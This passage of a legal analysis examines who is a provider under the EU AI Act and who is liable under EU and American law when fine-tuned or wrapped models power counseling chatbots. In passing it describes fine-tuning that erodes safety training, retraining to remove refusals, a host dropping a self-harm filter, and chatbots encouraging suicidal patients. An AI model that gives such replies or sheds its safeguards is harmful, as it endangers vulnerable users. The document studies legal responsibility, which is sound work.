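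A company that builds a high-risk system from downloaded bare weights is the provider because it made the system, regardless of Article 25. It must have a written agreement with its suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this rule, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open source. A hospital that builds such a system could therefore need an agreement with a model developer it has never dealt with. The usual open-weight licenses permit use of the model but don't commit the developer to providing this help. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms, which could cover this help if developers attached them to their downloads.

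### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules but left the model rules on schedule.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
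| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the eight listed areas |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The high-risk rules generally apply to systems already in service on the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Modifying an older system may therefore make it subject to them for the first time.

The Commission can now demand information from model providers, evaluate their models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office expects to try technical discussions with companies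 first and use its formal powers when those fail.

### One-third of the original training

Article 25 covers systems and does not mention changes to a model. The Act's introductory recitals note that people can fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones, but don't explain when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is whether the modification took more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original.

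The clinic in case A can work this out. Training takes about six operations for each weight and each token, a token being one of the fragments of text that a model processes. Suppose the original developer trained the 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 8×10⁹ × 1.5×10¹³ = 7.2×10²³ operations

The base model is therefore above the line for general-purpose models and well below the one for systemic risk. One-third of its training is 2.4×10²³ operations. If the clinic fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens of transcripts, it uses

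6 × 8×10⁹ × 10⁸ = 4.8×10¹⁸ operations

which is 50,000 times too little to make it a provider. An adapter would take somewhat less.

The number of weights appears in both calculations and cancels out, so only the amount of text matters in full fine-tuning. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly because a fixed one would treat the same fine-tuning data differently depending on the model's size. For case A, the threshold is 5 trillion tokens. A 50-minute counseling session is roughly 10,000 tokens, so the clinic trained on about 10,000 sessions and would have needed about 500 million to reach it.

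Modifiers often don't know how much computing power went into training the original model. If they can't be expected to find out or estimate it, the Commission instead uses one-third of the legal compute threshold for that class of model. That is about 3.3×10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10²² for any other general-purpose model. The clinic would still be almost 7,000 times below the lower figure. These substitutes are usually stricter than a threshold based on the original model's actual compute, because most models in each class used more than the minimum. A developer that keeps its figures secret can therefore make its modifiers more likely to become providers.

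The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it describes as forward-looking. Cursor's Composer 2 probably meets it, since Cursor says its own training used roughly three times as much computing power as the training of the Kimi base model. Cursor could argue that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose, but Hacker and Holweg reject that kind of argument because code is used in everything from hospitals to trading systems.

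A modifier that crosses the threshold needs documentation, a copyright policy and a data summary that cover only the modification and the data used for it. If the original model posed systemic risk, though, the modified one presumably does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the full set of safety duties. The original provider remains responsible for its own model, so, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out, both companies may have to comply. Under Article 25, by contrast, the new provider replaces the old one.

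The threshold applies only when someone other than the original provider makes the change. Further training by the original provider, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who made the modification. This factor points to the developer, who controls the weights.

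No revised version seems to have replaced these guidelines by December 2026. Mayer Brown dates them to 2026, apparently by mistake, since it describes the July 2025 criterion. CADE reports that a later set of answers from the AI Office links a modifier's duties to both the extent of the modification and the modifier's operational control over the resulting system. Operational control could eventually matter more than the one-third figure. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the Commission has said it may change its approach as the technology develops.

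### Who answers for smaller changes

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the computing power set by this threshold. The threshold is only an indication, so the European Commission could still treat a small but dangerous change as significant. But the Commission's *General FAQ* is less flexible. It says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances," which it specifies as using more than one-third of the original computing power. A modifier that relied on the FAQ would have good reason to complain if the Commission later applied a different standard.

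Even a flexible reading might not cover case A. The clinic's small model is about as general and as capable as before, and the Act classifies only the most advanced models as posing systemic risk. Although the model has become worse at responding to suicidal users, it may not have changed significantly in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which are the three criteria.

The guidelines do not clearly assign responsibility for changes below the threshold. Orrick read them as implying that it stays with the original provider. The Commission's reasoning supports this reading, because it justifies the threshold partly on the ground that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will alter systemic risk. That suggests the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. OpenAI attempted to foresee such effects with gpt-oss. But the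 duty to assess these risks applies only to models with systemic risk, so the developer of an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model has no comparable duty. Nor can that developer document a clinic's transcripts that it has never seen.

Orrick notes an exception for a modifier that markets the modified model under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg go further and would apply Article 25's naming rule to models by analogy, even without modification. In their example, a firm that offers its staff a rebranded GPT-4 or open-source model as "PromptCompany-GPT" becomes the model's provider. They suggest the firm could avoid this by using an invented name such as "UnicornGPT." That advice seems risky because an invented name can also be a trademark, and it tells users even less about who made the model.

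### Agent software and the missing role

Adding a system prompt, a filter or a set of tools uses no training compute, so nobody can reach the threshold that way. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, argue that the party who builds agent software around a model therefore does not fit neatly among the Act's providers, deployers (professional users), distributors and importers. That party may decide what the model can do, but it did not develop the model.

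Riegler and colleagues give three replies to the objection that anyone who puts an AI system into service is already a provider. First, agent software built to evaluate a model may stay inside a company and never reach the market. Second, Article 25's rule on substantial modification applies only to an existing high-risk system, and downloaded weights may not be one. Third, the duties of companies that build on general-purpose models mostly concern information and do not require them to assess what a model can do once it has new tools.

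Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The Commission also treats a general-purpose model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights.

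The argument about duties is stronger, because the Act usually classifies whoever builds an agent as a provider but requires little of them. A company that sells a travel-booking agent, for example, is plainly the provider of an AI system. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones, and outside the high-risk category the company mainly has to tell users they are dealing with AI. It could give the agent a customer's password and credit card without having to test how the model behaves with them.

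Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the Act's roles suit agents in general. The Act is based on the assumptions that people can define a system's boundaries when they release it, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that model providers, system providers and deployers have distinct jobs. All of these assumptions hold less well for an agent that picks up new tools as it works, and each company in the chain knows less about what the others have done.

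### Adding a risk assessment

Hacker and Holweg consider three ways of deciding when a modifier becomes a model provider. A purely risk-based rule would treat every fine-tune as potentially substantial until testing showed otherwise, which they think would overburden small companies. A purely compute-based rule is easy to follow but misses small changes with serious effects. They prefer a combination in which a modifier becomes a provider if it exceeds the one-third compute threshold or if a "consequence scan" shows that its change creates major risks.

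The scan borrows from a method that engineers use to anticipate failures. They list the ways a product could go wrong and rank them by how severe each failure would be, how often it might happen and how easily someone would notice it. Because the scan looks at consequences, it can cover wrappers as well as weights. Hacker and Holweg work through several examples:

- Retrieval from an ordinary company archive would not make anyone a model provider, but retrieval from the files of a nuclear oversight agency might.
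- A system prompt normally would not either, unless it called for something like hate speech or deception.
- A customized chatbot that poses as a doctor without safeguards could make its builder a provider.
- Light fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually be harmless, while a small set of biased or extremist examples could count as a substantial modification.
- Retraining a model to remove its refusals typically would count, however little computing power it took.

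Distillation falls outside the test, because they regard the result as a new model whose maker has all the duties of an original provider.

Hacker and Holweg argue by analogy with Article 25 and support this with a recital that limits a modifier's duties to its own modification. They argue that the recital would make little sense if modifiers never had duties. They imagine an organization that uses hate speech to fine-tune a model with systemic risk. If only original providers had duties, neither the organization nor the original developer would have to assess the result. The argument has force, but the legislature confined Article 25 to high-risk systems, and Hacker and Holweg accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

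The test would be hard to apply to the problem that best justifies it, emergent misalignment, which its proponents cite to show that small fine-tunes can have large and unexpected effects. A modifier who scans for foreseeable failures will notice hate speech in the training data, but will probably not predict that training on insecure code can affect answers on other subjects. Finding that out takes extensive testing of the finished model, which the scan was supposed to avoid. Two honest modifiers could also scan the same adapter and reach different conclusions because one has a fantasy game in mind and the other a counseling service.

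A simple threshold at least gives everyone the same answer. A modifier can check it in a few minutes, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent. Many models on Hugging Face are small fine-tunes by people without lawyers, and the AI Office could not review a risk assessment for each one. Most importantly, becoming the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model mainly means paperwork. The clinic in case A would have to describe its transcripts and adopt a copyright policy, but neither would require it to test the chatbot on suicidal patients. Hacker and Holweg make a similar point about the maintenance assistant with outdated manuals, and would leave its builder to liability law and the high-risk rules.

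The simple threshold is the better rule for ordinary models, provided that other laws deal with the harm. Hacker and Holweg's approach is more convincing for models with systemic risk. There are fewer of these models, and their providers must evaluate and reduce dangers, so it matters a great deal if someone can cheaply remove the safeguards without taking on those duties. A hobbyist who did so could not realistically carry out the evaluations and would have to stop distributing the model. That is arguably the right outcome, though the hobbyist would be hard to find in practice.

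### The four counseling cases

In all four cases, the original developer is the provider of the base model, assuming it released the model commercially in the EU. The table shows who else might become a provider.

| Case | New model provider under the one-third threshold | New model provider under Hacker and Holweg's test | System provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Probably the clinic | Clinic |
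| B | None | None, unless the prompt adds a major risk | Clinic |
| C | None | Possibly the hobbyist | No one with significant duties |
| D | None | Possibly the hosting company | App firm |

The clinics in cases A and B have the same duties for their chatbots, although only one of them changed any weights. How strict those duties are depends on what the clinics promise. Counseling is not one of the eight listed areas, but a chatbot presented as a treatment for depression may be a medical device, and it would be high-risk if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. The clinic would then have to meet the high-risk rules from August 2028. If the clinic offers the same chatbot as a friendly listener, it may only have to disclose that the chatbot is a machine and mark its text as AI-generated, even though patients in crisis could use it in the same way.

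The two clinics get different results under Hacker and Holweg's test. One of their examples is a chatbot that was trained without psychological warning signs and occasionally gives suicidal advice. They conclude that the company doing the training would typically become a model provider. A careless prompt from the clinic in case B could produce the same advice, but the clinic would become a model provider only if the prompt itself introduced a major risk.

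Almost no rule covers Case C. The hobbyist's adapter is far below the threshold and is not a system. Placing a model on the market also requires a commercial activity, and posting a file for free as a hobby probably isn't one. The repository is not the provider either, since the Commission assigns that role to whoever developed and uploaded the model. The users assemble a complete chatbot, but for themselves, and the Act does not impose a deployer's duties on people acting privately. Hacker and Holweg's scan might well flag an adapter designed to make a model more agreeable, but the lack of a commercial activity would still be an obstacle to treating the hobbyist as a provider.

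In case D, the hosting company does not become the responsible provider because it trained nothing and kept the model's original name. Removing the developer's filter would be a substantial modification only if the weights and the filter together already formed a high-risk system, which is unlikely for a general-purpose release. The app firm is responsible for the finished chatbot. The developer must publish information about the model, but the host has no clear duty to tell the app firm what it removed. But if the app is high-risk, Article 25 would require a written agreement between the app firm and the companies supplying its model and services, and a careful firm would use it to ask the host which safeguards are running.

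## Who pays for harm under product liability and negligence law

The AI Act's duties may make dangerous chatbots less likely, but a patient injured by one still has to bring a claim to get compensation, usually for product liability or negligence. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Negligence requires proof that someone failed to take reasonable care. In the EU, new product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. American rules differ from state to state, and most come from cases about machines.

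### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, a mistake the EU corrected in May. If a developer published a model in 2025 and a clinic downloads it in 2027, lawyers may disagree about whether the directive applies, because either date could count as when the model reached the market.

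Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is now a product, and according to the recitals it makes no difference whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. The recitals list AI systems as an example but do not mention AI models, and they exclude information, such as e-books and "the mere source code of software." A developer that published only weights would have a weak argument that a file of numbers is information, since nobody reads weights and the recitals cover software because it can cause damage when it runs. A weights file also fits the Directive's definition of a component, which includes any intangible item built into a product.

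Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Discrimination alone does not qualify, so drivers turned away by the biased insurance chatbot in Hacker and Holweg's example would have to seek compensation under a different law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A counseling chatbot that tells a suicidal patient that dying is reasonable would be hard to defend on either ground. A disclaimer would not be enough, because under the recitals a warning cannot cure an otherwise defective product. Nor would unpredictability excuse the manufacturer, which remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior.

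Where a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also consider any failure to prevent it. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm, and a self-harm filter fits the description too. The developer in the four counseling cases could therefore face a claim over its filter even if its model weights were not defective. One missed reply would not prove the filter defective, because nobody can reasonably expect a filter to catch everything.

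The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, the court can order a company to disclose its evidence, and it will presume a defect if the company does not comply. A patient suing over an altered model could therefore demand the tests that the clinic and the developer had already run instead of paying for new ones. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, without explaining how the AI works.

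### How far member states have got

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

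The Bundestag has since passed Germany's law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It was issued in the week of 8 October, the date that *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) had announced for the vote. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) says the new rules for apps and AI are expected to apply in Germany from 9 December. Austria will miss the deadline unless it legislates very quickly. On 4 December, *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported that the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

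An injured patient can lose a claim if their country is late in adopting the Directive. A directive binds governments, so a patient generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company. The country's courts must still interpret existing national law as consistently with the Directive as they can. The patient may also be able to sue the state for failing to adopt it, but recovering medical costs that way is slow.

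National laws will also differ a little. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, while Germany keeps it for most products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties," which could make it easier for patients to get help proving their claims.

### Component makers and modifiers

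Under the European Union directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one made, or puts their own name on it. The clinics in cases A and B are therefore manufacturers of their chatbots, whether or not they changed the model's weights. The original developer made a component. If a defect in that component made the chatbot defective, the patient can sue both the clinic and the developer, and the clinic is liable for that defect as well as any it introduced itself.

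The developer has two useful defenses. It can show that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model, or that the fault lies in the chatbot's design, not in the model it uses. Rerunning the base model, which Hacker and Holweg suggest for tracing faults, would provide the main evidence for both.

Someone who substantially modifies a finished product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it again becomes its manufacturer. Where product safety law defines a substantial modification, courts use that definition. Otherwise, a modification is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or raises the level of risk.

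The amount of computing power used doesn't determine whether a modification is substantial. A fine-tune that used 1/50,000 of the compute needed to make the clinic a model provider under the Commission's guidelines could still be substantial if it damaged the model's crisis responses. Hacker and Holweg want anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act to also become a new manufacturer under the Directive. That would work well if regulators accepted their risk-based test for providers. If regulators keep the compute threshold, this link would let modifiers of small models escape the liability rule, so it would be better to keep the two definitions separate.

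The foresight condition can favor careless developers. If a developer carefully studied how fine-tuning might damage its model, it has foreseen the change, so the modification may not count as substantial. It is easier to treat the modifier as the new manufacturer when the developer foresaw nothing. Courts could reduce this effect by requiring the risk assessment to cover the particular change, not just the possibility of fine-tuning.

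A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This defense works well for physical goods, where a company that replaces a used machine's motor should not have to pay for harm caused by a cracked frame. It is a poor fit for fine-tuning because a model's crisis responses are not stored in one identifiable part, and Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary helpful examples can damage safety behavior that the examples never mention. An integrator that only added a search tool would have a better chance of proving that it did not affect the defective part.

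### Does an open license put modifications under the developer's control?

The phrase "outside the manufacturer's control" could expose open-weight developers to liability for defects that others introduce. Under the European Union directive, a manufacturer controls a modification if it makes the change itself or "authorises or consents to" somebody else making it. An open-weight license expressly authorizes everyone to modify the model. If the directive is read literally, the developer would control every fine-tune. The rule about modifiers would not apply to those fine-tunes, and the developer would lose the defense that the defect arose after release.

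The European Union recitals support the opposite view but do not quite settle the matter. Under them, a manufacturer does not consent to a third party's component merely by making its addition technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. That passage covers components and services, not modifications, and a license does more than fail to prohibit. Still, the literal reading would defeat the purpose of a rule meant to reach people who alter products independently. A court should require consent to something more specific than modification in general. A developer that accepts a customer's training data and runs the fine-tuning on its own servers has given such consent.

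A manufacturer also retains control for as long as it can supply updates. This clearly covers a company that hosts its own model. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on a clinic's computers. Under the recitals, a manufacturer would not be liable when the owner fails to install an available safety update.

### Free software inside a paid product

The EU Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Its recitals describe such software as having openly shared source code and being free for anyone to use, modify and redistribute. A model whose license forbids certain uses probably doesn't fit that description. Weights released under Apache 2.0 come closer, but a developer that keeps its training code and data secret has not shared everything that might count as the source.

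The commercial condition matters more. A free release can still be commercial, because the Directive covers free products that companies supply as part of their business. It probably covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid hosting, though the recitals don't discuss that business model. It doesn't cover a student who posts a model for others to study.

Under the Directive, when a company builds non-commercial free software into a paid product, the company rather than the software's author is liable for the software's defects. Suppose a startup loads the hobbyist's adapter from case C into a counseling app that costs €10 a month. If the adapter makes the app dangerous, the patient can recover full compensation from the startup. The startup cannot recover that money from the hobbyist under the Directive, because the hobbyist was never liable under it. A negligence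 claim against the hobbyist under national law remains possible, but the adapter's license will usually disclaim liability to the startup.

Making the startup pay is sensible because it chose the adapter, could have tested it and earns money from it. The rule also gives companies a reason to choose carefully what they download.

### Design defects and warnings in American law

American courts often start from the Restatements, summaries of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the 1998 Restatement on products, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. Some states instead test whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers would expect, or allow either test. For a fine-tuned model, the alternative design might be to mix safety examples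 into the training data, which reduced but did not eliminate the damage to the model's safety in Qi and colleagues' experiments.

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. For an original developer, the obvious warning is that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. The developer normally has no contact with patients, so it would warn the clinic instead. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court held that a supplier may rely on an intermediary to pass on a warning if that reliance is reasonable. A paragraph in a model card is probably enough for a firm with its own engineers. It may not be enough for a counseling clinic, and it doesn't help someone who received a merged copy without the card.

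Both claims require a product, and American courts have not settled whether software is one. Chatbots are even harder to classify because the injury comes from words. Hilbert (2026) observes in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that courts have no clear basis for separating the product from the speech when the speech causes the harm.

### Changes after sale

The older Restatement, from 1965, made a seller strictly liable only if the product reached the user "without substantial change." Manufacturers still rely on this idea when a buyer has altered the product.

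In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that the manufacturer of a plastic-molding machine was not liable for its design after a customer altered it, even though the manufacturer might have foreseen the change. The customer, a factory, had cut a hole in the machine's safety gate to speed up production, and a worker was injured when his hand went through the hole. The court reasoned that a manufacturer must make a safe product but does not have to make one that customers cannot make unsafe.

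Other states give foreseeability more weight. In *Soler v. Castmaster* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court let a claim continue against the maker of an altered casting machine, because a maker can remain liable if it could have foreseen the alteration and the original design contributed to the injury. An open-weight developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen alterations, because it released the model for people to alter and licensed it on those terms. Its better argument is that the original design did not contribute to the injury.

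Even in New York, an alteration does not block every claim. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a teenage employee lost a hand and part of his arm. Hobart, the manufacturer, knew that many customers removed these guards. The court ruled that a manufacturer may have to warn about the danger of removing a guard even if it would not be liable for the design. Researchers have documented how easily model safeguards are lost, so a model's original developer is now in a similar position to Hobart. It can tell those who modify the model what to test, even though it cannot easily stop them from modifying it.

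### When a model is only a component

The component-parts doctrine limits the liability of suppliers whose goods end up in other companies' products. Under the 1998 Restatement, a supplier is liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into a product and the integration made that product defective. A company that sells a sound valve does not otherwise have to study every machine that contains one.

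A wrapped model fits this doctrine fairly well, because the clinic in case B could delete its prompt and filter and still have exactly the weights the developer released. The comparison with a valve is strained in one respect, because the model writes every word the patient reads rather than performing one small function.

Fine-tuning makes the part harder to identify. If the clinic in case A retrained all the weights, the chatbot no longer contains the original model. The model is more like steel that a factory has melted and mixed with another metal. An adapter can be removed, but while it runs, it and the base model contribute to the same calculations.

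Physical separability should not decide the case, however, because the doctrine depends on the part's condition when it left the supplier. A saved copy of the base model can show that condition, regardless of what happened to the clinic's copy, just as a steel supplier can test a sample from the original batch.

The second half of the doctrine usually favors an open-weight developer. Wang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning modifies a model that already works, and that its developer need not know how or why anyone will fine-tune it. A developer in that position has not participated in the integration. It does participate if its engineers help a customer choose training data or if it runs the fine-tuning itself.

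It is harder to decide when a general-purpose model is defective on its own. A model that responds badly to one in 50 suicidal messages might be tolerable as a tool for writing birthday poems but not as a counselor. The developer will argue that the clinic is responsible for deciding whether the model is suitable for counseling. The patient can answer that suicidal people will use any popular chat model, which is presumably why the developer trained its model to recommend a crisis line.

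### Negligence and foreseeability

Negligence law covers people whom strict product liability does not, including hobbyists who sell nothing and clinics, which American courts usually treat as service providers. The patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the injury.

Whether a risk was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria et al., 2026) cites Selbst's argument that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is transparent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) replies in effect that a defendant only has to foresee the kind of harm, not how it comes about, so a system's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. The second view is more convincing for counseling chatbots. A clinic could not predict the exact sentence its model would write, but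 everyone involved could predict that a suicidal patient might get a harmful reply. Selbst's argument is stronger for failures like emergent misalignment, at least before researchers published findings about them.

Reed and colleagues also observe that developers know their models' limitations but not how people will use them, while the companies that customize a model know the setting but often have weaker technical skills. Each party's duty of care should therefore reflect what it could find out with reasonable effort. For example, a developer can test how ordinary fine-tuning affects crisis responses and publish the results.

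In the invented test results for case A, the clinic's version failed on 4 percent of messages and the base model with its filter failed on 1 percent, so the chance that the fine-tune caused a given harmful reply is about 75 percent. American civil courts usually require a fact to be more likely than not, so the patient would succeed on this point. If the clinic's version had failed on 1.8 percent of messages, the chance would be 44 percent and the patient would probably lose, even though the fine-tune had nearly doubled the risk. Evidence about the particular conversation could change either result.

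The patient must also show that the reply caused the injury. Many American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions, notably where the defendant had a special duty to prevent it. A clinic that took on a patient for counseling may well have had that duty, while a developer that published model weights for general conversation can more easily argue that it did not.

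### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither a clinic that retrained a model nor a company that hosted one can use this defense.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case Blycha and colleagues mention, the airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the passenger about C$800.

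AB 316 bars only the defense that the AI acted by itself. The patient still has to prove a defect or a lack of care, and defendants may present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other parties. For example, a hosting company in California may not argue that the model decided by itself to encourage a patient's death, but it may argue that the developer's training made that reply likely or that the app firm should have added a filter.

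### What courts have decided so far

The closest American case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play fictional characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google, where the app's founders had worked on similar technology.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product only for claims about defects in its design, not for claims about the ideas and expressions in it. Hilbert describes the decision more broadly, as having treated an entire chatbot as a product. Conway also declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

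Google argued that it had not made the app. Conway allowed the claim that Google was liable as a component supplier, because Garcia had alleged that it substantially participated in integrating its models into Character.AI. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim, so it had not been proved that Google supplied a defective component or took part in the design. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so there will be no verdict on either point.

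*Garcia* is weak authority for holding a developer liable after a stranger downloads its weights, because the claim against Google depended on its alleged close relationship with the company that built the app. If anything, the ruling suggests that a plaintiff suing a supplier with no such relationship would have to base the claim on a defect in the model itself.

Commentators sometimes describe early rulings as if they were final. Hilbert writes that a company using AI to screen job applicants "was held liable" in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). But the court only allowed a claim to proceed on the theory that the software vendor had acted as employers' agent, as Blycha and colleagues note. Only one of the four American cases Hilbert discusses, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, reached a jury, and it concerned the design of social media apps.

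In *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed on 16 November 2026, California alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and that it made misleading statements about safety, according to Blycha and colleagues. No court has ruled on these allegations, which concern a developer's own conduct. The case could eventually clarify what care a developer must take before anyone else gets the model, but it does not address who is liable when one company's model causes harm after another has fine-tuned or wrapped it. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided that question.

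### The four counseling cases under both systems

Suppose that in each case the patient acts on the chatbot's reply and is seriously injured, and that the developer released its model commercially after the new EU rules took effect.

| Case | EU directive | American law |
|---|---|---|
| A | Clinic, plus the developer if its weights or filter were defective | Clinic for negligence, and possibly the developer for failing to warn |
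| B | Same as A | Clinic for negligence, and the developer if its model was defective |
| C | Probably nobody, unless the base model was defective | Possibly the hobbyist, for negligence |
| D | App firm, probably with the hosting company | App firm and hosting company |

In case A, the EU clinic is liable without proof of carelessness. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, but this defense should fail because the EU recitals judge it by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by what a small clinic knew, and Qi and colleagues published their findings in 2023. In the United States, the patient would have to prove that the clinic was careless, and the clinic's failure to test on suicidal messages would be strong evidence. The developer could raise the alteration defense against a design claim, but it would still need to show that it had warned about fine-tuning.

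The clinic in case B is in almost the same position. The main difference is that nobody changed the weights, so the developer would have to argue that the clinic's prompt caused the reply. Investigators could check this by removing the prompt.

The patient in case C has the least chance of recovering compensation. The hobbyist posted the adapter for free and outside any business, so the Directive does not apply, and American strict liability covers only commercial sellers. A negligence claim is possible in principle, because making a model more agreeable creates an obvious danger that it will agree with someone who wants to die, and a short warning would have taken little effort. But courts may hesitate to impose a duty on a person who published a free file, and the user chose to load it. If the base model gives safe replies without the adapter, its developer also has a good defense.

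In case D, the app firm is the manufacturer of the app in the EU and the seller of it in the United States. The hosting company's position is less certain, but it probably made a defective component, because it built and sold a service that became part of the app. Dropping the filter may not be a substantial modification under the Directive if the developer's risk assessment foresaw that some companies would run the model without it. Even if a court called the hosting company a mere distributor, it could be liable if it failed to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own distributor, within a month of the patient's request. Denmark proposes to keep a stricter rule. Under that rule, as Reed Smith describes it, a distributor has to prove that it did not make the product dangerous, which a company that removed a suicide filter would struggle to do.

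Under American law, the outcome in case D resembles those in the cases about missing machine guards. The developer supplied a safety filter and recommended its use, so the developer should be safe from most claims, at least if it explained why the filter mattered. The hosting company removed the filter to save time. It can defend itself by showing that the filter would have let the reply through anyway.

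### How a court might divide the damages

Suppose the patient in case A suffers losses of 1 million dollars or euros, made up of 600,000 in medical bills and lost income and 400,000 in pain and suffering. Suppose also that a court finds both the developer and the clinic liable.

An American jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, using no set formula, after considering how badly the party behaved and how much its conduct contributed to the harm. In *Liriano*, the jury assigned 5 percent to the manufacturer and 95 percent to the supermarket, and a second jury put a third of the fault on the injured worker. In the EU, national law determines what one liable company can recover from another.

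A court could start from the test results. About a quarter of the harmful replies would have happened without the fine-tune, which suggests that the developer should pay a quarter of the damages and the clinic three-quarters. The court could change those shares if, for example, the developer had hidden evidence that fine-tuning was dangerous. These shares apply only if the developer is liable at all. The developer owes nothing if failing on 1 percent of messages is not a defect and it gave a proper warning.

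The division of liability matters most to the patient when one party is bankrupt. The Directive makes the responsible companies jointly and severally liable, so the patient can collect the full amount from any of them. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share. In California negligence cases, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, but each pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering.

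| Rule | Patient recovers if the clinic cannot pay | Patient recovers if the developer cannot pay |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| California, negligence | 700,000 | 900,000 |
| Florida | 250,000 | 750,000 |

If the clinic is bankrupt, a California patient collects the full $600,000 in economic losses from the developer, but only a quarter of the $400,000 for pain and suffering. In strict liability cases, California courts can hold each company that supplied the same defective product liable for the whole amount, including pain and suffering.

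Under joint liability, if one defendant goes bankrupt, the other bears the loss instead of the patient. That is hard on a developer with a 25 percent share, but the developer can insure itself or choose its customers more easily than an injured person can. An open-weight developer is less able to choose its customers because it doesn't know who modifies its model.

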